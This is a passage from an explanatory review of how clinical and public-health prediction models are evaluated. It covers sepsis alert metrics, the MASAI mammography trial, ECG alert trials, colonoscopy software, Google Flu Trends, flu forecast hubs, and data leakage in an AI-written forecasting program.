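This selection makes the model look better in two ways. First, it leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. If the model flagged someone on Monday and Tuesday but sepsis began on Friday, those alerts would not count against it. Second, patients without sepsis had little time to reach a high score, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. Clinicians could not select scores this way at the bedside, because they would have to know when sepsis will begin.

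For the analysis by prediction, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a patient's stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They then averaged the results across hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

| | One score per stay | Every prediction | Every prediction, with repeat alerts muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
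| PPV | 14.5% | 4% | Not given |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 | Not given |

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to avoid overwhelming staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. For example, an alert nine hours before sepsis begins counts as false because it is an hour too early, and further alerts are then muted until one hour before onset. Early alerts were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so muting often hid later alerts.

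The eight-hour limit probably understates the model's value, because an alert nine hours early could still help if it led a doctor to examine the patient. The hourly method also gives weight to later periods, which have few cases because 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours.

The gap may be smaller for tuned versions. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of a tuned version with an AUROC of 0.89 per hospital stay and 0.84 per prediction. In the four health systems in Wong's study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. But false alarms remained a problem there, because only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis.

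The right way to count depends on what staff do after an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, per-stay figures are more relevant. If a nurse has to reassess the patient after every alert, per-prediction figures better reflect the workload.

### A sepsis model that worked elsewhere

Some models keep their accuracy in new hospitals. One is Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that Duke Health developed. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites.

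The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.177 and 0.252. At many useful cut-offs, most of the flagged patients would therefore still not have had sepsis.

The test used past records from emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict than on a ward. Its AUROCs therefore don't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's version 2, which had an AUROC of 0.90 in a separate study of emergency visits. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients.

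### Models that failed in other clinical trials

Prediction models can also fail to carry over from one carefully run clinical trial to another. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict which patients' symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They had outcomes for 1,513 patients and used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 0.50 if the model were guessing.

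| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 |
| Train on one trial, test on another | 0.54 |
| Train on four trials, test on the fifth | 0.54 |

Only three of the 20 pairs of trials gave results better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the patients differed too much between trials, the trials didn't collect the right data, or the outcomes depended on details of each trial, such as how it recruited patients.

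Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the models had too many predictors. They used only 33, which were 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. When they mixed patients from 18 trials, so that differences between trials could not explain a failure, a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random numbers reduced it to 0.53, close to Chekroud's result. Several models combined reached 0.68 in three trials that they had not used for training.

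*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports models that transferred between two groups of people with psychosis, though their balanced accuracies were modest, at 63.5% to 65.7%. Since these models transferred, overfitting plausibly explains much of the failure in Chekroud's study, and dataset shift may have played a smaller part.

### Recalibration, tuning and monitoring

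The simplest remedy is recalibration. A common method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to local data:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Changing $a$ raises or lowers all the risks, and changing $b$ spreads them out or brings them closer together. These changes would largely correct the predictions at the hypothetical hospital where every group had half the expected risk. They would not help much at the cancer centre. Doctors there would learn that a flag means a risk of about 8%, but the model still couldn't distinguish sepsis from the effects of chemotherapy.

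Local tuning goes further and refits the model's internal numbers to a hospital's own patients. It can improve the ranking as well as the calibration, but it needs much more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for version 2, which a small hospital might take years to collect. Tuning can also fit the model to local practices that later change, and it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so results from one hospital apply less directly to another.

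The evidence for tuning version 2 is incomplete because all four sites in Wong's study had tuned it, and their results still varied widely. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured per hospital stay, which is in the middle of the four sites' range. The best test would be to run tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

Whichever remedy a hospital chooses, it needs to validate the model locally. Patel and colleagues advise running a model silently before using it and budgeting for continued monitoring. Even a basic test, such as estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points, requires about 370 sepsis cases, or some 11,000 stays at the Tufts sepsis rate of 3.3%.

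Monitoring for drift, meaning a gradual change in accuracy, is harder once staff can see the alerts. If doctors treat flagged patients early and prevent sepsis, correct warnings will look like false alarms. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis in Wong's study. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced version 2, which is somewhat reassuring. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that anyone retraining Sepsis Watch must allow for the same feedback.

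### Why validation is never finished

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 article by Van Calster and three colleagues, makes the strongest version of this argument. No two hospitals have the same patients, equipment and medical practices, and even the hospital that tested the model will change when it replaces a laboratory machine, opens a cancer ward or updates its treatment rules.

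Outside tests are still useful. Epic's deterioration model performed about as well on average in external tests as the company had reported, and Sepsis Watch had similar results at four new sites. Consistent results in varied hospitals are a good reason to expect a model to work in another one. But even within one network, the same model can have an AUROC of 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. A hospital therefore still has to measure performance on its own patients, choose its own threshold, and repeat the test when its patients or practices change.

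## Effects on patients in trials

A model can stay accurate in every new hospital without helping patients. It produces a number or a warning on a screen, and patients benefit only if doctors and nurses do something differently after seeing it.

### Why an accurate model may not help

Staff may ignore a model's warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. There may also be no effective treatment, or the warning may come too late or when doctors already suspect the problem, as with many of the sepsis patients in Michigan.

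A model's benefit shrinks at each step between an alert and a patient's survival. Suppose a model flags 800 of 1,000 patients who have a dangerous condition, a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors are already treating 600 of the 800, staff act on half of the other 200 alerts, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those 100 patients. The model would save five lives per 1,000 patients with the condition. If 15% would otherwise have died, a trial would need about 80,000 of these patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This is one reason most trials measure something that changes more easily, such as the number of new diagnoses.

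Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

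### Predictions that make themselves come true

A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy can raise a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model divides 200 intensive care patients into two equal groups and predicts that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second will die. With full treatment, only 60 of the 100 patients in the first group would die. But doctors believe the prediction and withdraw life support from some of these patients, and 90 die, as predicted.

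| | Everyone fully treated | Care withdrawn from some flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged (90 predicted) | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among the other 100 (30 predicted) | 30 | 30 |
| PPV | 60% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Thirty people have died because of the model, and it now appears to rank patients better and to be perfectly calibrated. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will learn the same mistake.

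A silent trial beforehand, in which doctors do not see the predictions, would have revealed the error. Once doctors can see the predictions, only a comparison with similar patients whose doctors cannot see them would reveal it.

### The MASAI mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether software could be used to select which scans need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

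Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report a trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score.

1. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
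2. The radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which they were told to display only after reading the images themselves.
3. The program labelled the riskiest 1% separately. Radiologists were told to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, and these received standard readings instead. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the results reflect the whole system's performance, including these failures.

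Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some grew quickly after the scan, and others were missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, after every woman had been followed for two years.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
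|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is a strong result for a health service short of radiologists.

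### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its target because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

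Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% reduction in interval cancers, a difference of 11 cases among almost 106,000 women, as an established effect. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* does so in its title, and the press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also says that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says there were 12% fewer, which is true of the women in the trial, but gives no confidence interval. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

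The same caution applies to the claim of fewer aggressive cancers. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and the other group had 59, but Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) points out that the trial was too small for a formal comparison of cancer types.

The two groups were formed at random, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. But by the end of the follow-up, doctors had found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be either cancers found earlier than they otherwise would have been, which is the aim of screening, or cancers that would never have caused trouble, which is overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

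Hernström and colleagues give some reasons to expect a real benefit. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. If the software only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds, so those rounds should help to settle the question. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science for *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for breast cancer mortality. But MASAI did not show that AI lowers the interval cancer rate, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

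The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly very experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, describes two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). In a Korean study where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000. The reviewers calculated an average across the three studies but advise against using it, because each study tested a different use of AI.

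Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. The evidence supports using AI to reduce the number of readings without detecting fewer cancers, provided that the regions keep counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

### Alerts from electrocardiograms

Neural networks can detect a weakly pumping heart from an ECG, and three randomised trials have tested whether telling doctors the result leads to more diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest, EAGLE, which randomly assigned 120 US primary care teams to receive the network's results or not. Their 22,641 patients had no known heart failure. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that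 a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, with reminders if the clinician neither ordered one nor explained why not.

Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the AI group were newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% in the other group. Among patients the network flagged, 49.6% had an echocardiogram when their clinicians knew the result and 38.1% when they didn't. Even with reminders, about half of the flagged patients in the AI group did not get this test, which would have confirmed or ruled out a low ejection fraction.

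*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial in 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. With alerts, 1.5% of patients were newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction within 30 days, compared with 1.1% without them. The alerts did not lead to more echocardiograms, but among flagged patients who had one, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% without alerts. Doctors in the alert group consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan. Patients died at about the same rate in both groups (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.17).

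Taj and colleagues judged this trial to be at high risk of bias. The trial's researchers changed the main outcome and the length of follow-up, and updated the public registration after they finished collecting data. They also assigned patients by medical record number, which staff could in principle have known.

The third trial enrolled pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Ahmed and colleagues combined all three trials and found 36% more new diagnoses with AI (95% interval 12% to 64%), or one more for every 204 people screened. But everyone in the AI group of the Nigerian trial had an echocardiogram at the start, which would find weak hearts with or without an ECG network. Ahmed and colleagues rate the evidence in their meta-analysis as "high certainty" in the text but "low" in the table, and the lower rating fits these trials better.

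Earlier diagnosis could plausibly prevent heart failure because treatment works, but Bollmann and colleagues note that neither the US nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show this.

### An alert for risk of death

In another Taiwanese trial, the network predicted death instead of a specific heart problem. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported on 15,965 patients of 39 doctors, randomly assigned to an alert group or a control group. If a patient in the alert group had a high-risk ECG, the doctor received a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. If the effect is real, the system prevented about one death per 140 patients.

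The trial's benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, so Taj and colleagues treat the result cautiously, although they rated the trial at low risk of bias. But a working alert should produce this pattern, since only those patients' doctors received warnings. The trial's researchers had also planned this comparison in advance, and the hazard ratio in these patients was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.90).

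There are better reasons for caution. The confidence interval for the overall result only just excludes no effect. The alert did not tell doctors what was wrong, and high-risk ECGs in the control group were also associated with deaths from cancer and sepsis, so it is unclear what the doctors did that saved lives. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Their risk of cardiac death was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% among flagged patients in the control group. This 93% reduction is far larger than most heart treatments achieve and is based on very few deaths. Many of the researchers could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A trial by another group in another country would be the best check.

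### Sepsis alerts and deaths

The best-known claim that a sepsis alert saves lives is about TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins. It monitored 590,736 patients in five US hospitals and flagged 6,877 people with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among these patients if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

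The system had flagged every patient in the study, so the study compared quick responses to alerts with slow or missing ones, not patients with and without alerts. A clinician is more likely to confirm an alert quickly when the patient has obvious signs of infection or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might do better anyway. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "trial" and credits TREWS's results largely to the nurses and doctors who helped to design the system. Their involvement may well have helped, but the study did not test this.

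Later evidence has a stronger design or measures deaths, but none of it does both well.

| System | Comparison | Patients with sepsis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, US | Before and after its introduction in two emergency departments | 6,217 | Deaths 1.9 points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) |
| Warning to doctors and pharmacists, US | Randomised by patient | 598 | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
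| Shared display, Thailand | Randomised by shift, against a simpler rule-based alert | 574 | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour, instead of 60.1% |

The fall in deaths with COMPOSER could have another cause, because hospitals change many things over time. Its researchers modelled how many patients would have died without the system, but they had no comparison hospital without it over the same period. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded that they would notify a doctor immediately, which suggests that the alerts mattered.

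The two randomised trials were far too small to detect a realistic change in deaths. In the US trial, patients in the intervention group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those given standard care. In the Thai trial, the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes.

The evidence on deaths is somewhat better for a programme that covered patients who were deteriorating for any reason. Nurses working remotely reviewed a model's hourly scores and called hospital response teams when they were worried. The programme started at different times in 19 US hospitals, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting. The risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals that started first may also have been better organised, which could explain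 some of the difference. Taj and colleagues conclude with moderate certainty that alerts make care faster and more complete, but they rate the evidence that patients benefit as low certainty.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

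Doctors who find more adenomas generally have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so the detection rate is the standard measure of quality. But most of the extra adenomas found in the first trial were under 10 mm, and most small adenomas never become cancer. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths. Each extra finding can also lead to a removal, a laboratory test and an earlier repeat colonoscopy.

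Guideline bodies disagreed about this trade-off in 2025. A panel writing for *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. All three agreed that the software finds more growths, but they differed over whether a small and uncertain reduction in cancer is worth the extra procedures, which depends partly on what patients value.

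### Detection without the software

Doctors who come to rely on the software may get worse at finding adenomas without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

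Other explanations are possible because the study had no comparison centres that never had the software, and different patients came in the two periods. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the second period they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients even with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since trials show that the software raises detection, this suggests that something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

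Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A temporary lapse in attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, though it would harm patients just as much when the software was unavailable. Sánchez treats the study as a reason to investigate further, which seems right. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then measure how well each group performs without it.

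The software can also mislead doctors while they are using it. Sánchez reports experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez also reports a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians who had been trained in how AI works.

### Reviews of randomised trials

Randomised trials of medical AI are still few compared with the number of published models. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* counted 88 trials before Lin's, which appeared in 2024. Most measured intermediate results such as finding a polyp, and none had death as its main outcome. A 2024 scoping review by Han and colleagues found 86 trials, concentrated in gastroenterology and radiology. Of these, 70 (81%) reported a positive main result.

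That success rate probably overstates how well the technology works. Journals are more likely to publish positive trials, many trials took place at a single centre, and software that highlights polyps is very likely to increase the number of polyps found. Plana and colleagues (2022) also found poor reporting in an earlier review of 41 trials. None of the trials met every item of CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist for AI trials, and 38 did not analyse the errors the AI made.

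Reviews of single fields find the same shortage of evidence about effects on patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured what happened in real care. Taj and colleagues found nine studies, six of them randomised, that compared ordinary care with AI systems doctors had used in general adult medicine. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four, Lin's, was randomised.

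A summary of a randomised trial can lose the benefit of randomisation. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, reports that AI consistently improved diagnosis across seven trials of early detection and prevention. One of these trials tested a model that chose patients at six English clinics for heart rhythm tests. Doctors diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 5.63% of high-risk patients in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The review also reports a rate of 9.41% among those in the AI group who had the tests. But people who accept a test may differ from people who don't, so comparing them with the whole control group brings back the selection problem that randomisation had removed.

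## Outbreak forecasting and the monitoring of drug and vaccine safety

Public health agencies use machine learning on data from whole populations to forecast epidemics and to detect when a drug or vaccine may be harming people. Much of this data is indirect. A search for "fever" or a report of a seizure after a vaccination shows that somebody was worried, but not that anyone had flu or that the vaccine caused the seizure. People also search and report more when an illness is in the news, so searches and reports can increase even if the illness isn't spreading. Forecasters have no individual diagnoses to check their results against, only official counts, which agencies often revise for weeks.

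Examples are also scarce. A hospital can train a model on 50,000 patients, but ten years of flu data contain only ten winters.

### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly figures on the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures come out one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from searches with a delay of about a day. Its developers chose the search terms automatically:

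1. They counted how often people in each part of the US made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week from 2003.
2. They tested every search on its own with the model $\text{logit}(I) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$, where $I$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the search's share of all searches and $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. They ranked the searches by how well these estimates matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, using weeks left out of the fitting.
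4. They added the top searches together and found that 45 gave the best match.

The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for the 2007–08 season, whose data had not been used in any of these steps.

The top 100 searches included "high school basketball", which has nothing to do with flu but has its season in winter. The developers left it out, but it was a warning sign that the method could not separate searches related to flu from searches that were only seasonal. They had picked 45 searches out of 50 million using only four winters of data, and they tested the method on another ordinary winter.

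### The errors of 2009 and 2012–13

A new flu virus began to spread in the US in spring 2009, when flu-related searches were falling after the winter. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures for this wave and for the severe winter of 2012–13. The last column of the table compares Google's estimates with official figures for illness above the usual seasonal level over the whole outbreak.

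| Outbreak | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess illness ÷ official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, US | 2.7% of visits | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Spring 2009, New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| 2012–13, US | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.7 |
| 2012–13, New York City | 5.9% | 12.7% | 3.0 |

Google Flu Trends missed almost all of the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google introduced a new model in September 2009, fitted partly to data from the start of the pandemic. Google also replaced its old estimates with the new model's, which put the spring wave at 94% of its official size, but this was a fit to known data, not a prediction. The same model later overestimated the 2012–13 flu season and put its national peak three weeks late.

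During both failures, Google's weekly national estimates rose and fell with the official figures, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. Google had chosen its searches by correlation, which does not measure scale, just as the AUROC does not measure calibration. Correlation could therefore be high even when the estimates were far too high or too low.

Healthy people look up flu when they hear about a bad season, so news coverage is the usual explanation for the overestimates of 2012–13. It can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Two changes to Google's search engine could also have increased searches about flu without an increase in flu itself. Google said in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Olson and colleagues also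 suggest that the outbreaks differed from earlier ones in timing, place and the ages of those affected. Google never published the full list of searches it used, so outsiders could not determine what caused the errors.

### Old official counts did better

Projections from the CDC's delayed figures, adjusted for the time of year, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Flu Trends did. Combining the CDC figures with Flu Trends reduced the average error to 0.23 points, so the search data did add useful information.

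Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that most comparisons of Google's flu estimates with CDC data used the CDC's final figures. In real time, officials have only a first release based on incomplete reports. Kandula and Shaman therefore measured both Google's estimates and the first releases against the final figures. Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the first releases excluding the 2012–13 season, and about 33 times in that season.

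They then fitted a random forest to the latest Google estimate and the previous three weeks of data from both sources. If Google's figures have recently been double the official ones, such a model can learn to scale the next estimate down. The correction cut Google's error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate overall than the CDC's first releases, and they improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in most regions.

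Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but researchers still combine search data with official counts. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a model that was twice as accurate as a combination of Flu Trends and past counts. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, use the same two kinds of data to warn of outbreaks of several diseases.

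### Forecast hubs

Forecasting models can look more accurate on old data than they are, and the best safeguard is to publish forecasts before the outcome is known. The CDC has run a flu forecasting competition, FluSight, every season since 2013 except 2020–21. In recent seasons, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), a few dozen teams have submitted forecasts each week from October to May, predicting flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead for every state and the whole country. The University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar forecasting hub for covid-19. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), Europe has had a hub for respiratory illness since 2023, which covers 26 countries.

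Teams submit a range of possibilities instead of a single number. In FluSight, they give 23 quantiles, such as the number of admissions that they think has a 10% chance of being too high. These make up a median and 11 intervals around it. If an interval from $l$ to $u$ should contain the true number $y$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, its score is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

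where the distance is zero if $y$ falls inside. Lower scores are better. The table shows two forecasts with 80% intervals, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each admission outside the interval costs 10 points.

| Actual admissions | Score for "100 to 200" | Score for "140 to 160" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 20 |
| 180 | 100 | 220 |
| 230 | 400 | 720 |

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores for all of a forecast's prediction intervals with the error of its median. Confident forecasts score well when they are right and badly when they are wrong, so teams do best on average by reporting their real uncertainty.

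The WIS is measured in admissions, so large states and severe outbreaks dominate its average. Hubs therefore also report a relative WIS, which compares models on the same forecasts. A model's rank can depend on which score is used. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, a neural network that fills in the rest of a flu season much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 models on WIS but 11th on relative WIS. A year earlier it ranked 24th of 27 on WIS, and its intervals were much too narrow, with only 29% of outcomes falling within its 50% intervals.

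### Single models and the ensemble

Hubs also combine the submissions into an ensemble, often by taking the median of the teams' answers for each quantile. If five models predict 70, 90, 110, 130 and 400 admissions, the median is 110, so the extreme forecast does not distort the result. Forecasts are usually compared with a baseline that repeats the latest count, as *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) explains.

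The covid-19 ensemble was rarely the most accurate for any one prediction but beat every individual model on average, according to *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (2021). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that the FluSight ensemble was also among the top forecasts in each of the ten flu seasons it analysed. No type of model was consistently best. In the earlier seasons, when teams forecast doctor visits, statistical models generally beat both machine learning models and mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads. Statistical models did not consistently beat the others in the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to do better.

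CDC notes in *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) that a single model can still outperform an ensemble, especially when there are few models to combine. These forecasts are for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies and older people.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

In 2025 Google researchers described a system, later named Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a language model writes a forecasting program, tests it, and keeps rewriting the versions that score best. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that ERA beat the covid-19 hub's ensemble in a test on the 2024–25 season. ERA's average weighted interval score (WIS) was 25.9 and the ensemble's was 29.1, an improvement of 11%.

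But the hub's teams made their forecasts during the season, while Google's program made its forecasts afterwards using corrected data, which is a form of leakage. Suppose hospitals have reported 60 admissions by the forecast date, and late reports later raise the figure to 100. A program given the figure of 100 has a much better starting point for forecasting the next week's admissions than a team that had only the 60, which would probably forecast too few.

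Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed. In the table, a value below 1 means that Google's program outperformed the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
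| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The program had no advantage where the data hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week, those with the largest revisions, accounted for 20% of the reported improvement. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the improvement. The scores in the middle rows could reflect a small real gain, but even small revisions leak some information. Bracher and Funk still consider it impressive that a program written by AI matched the ensemble.

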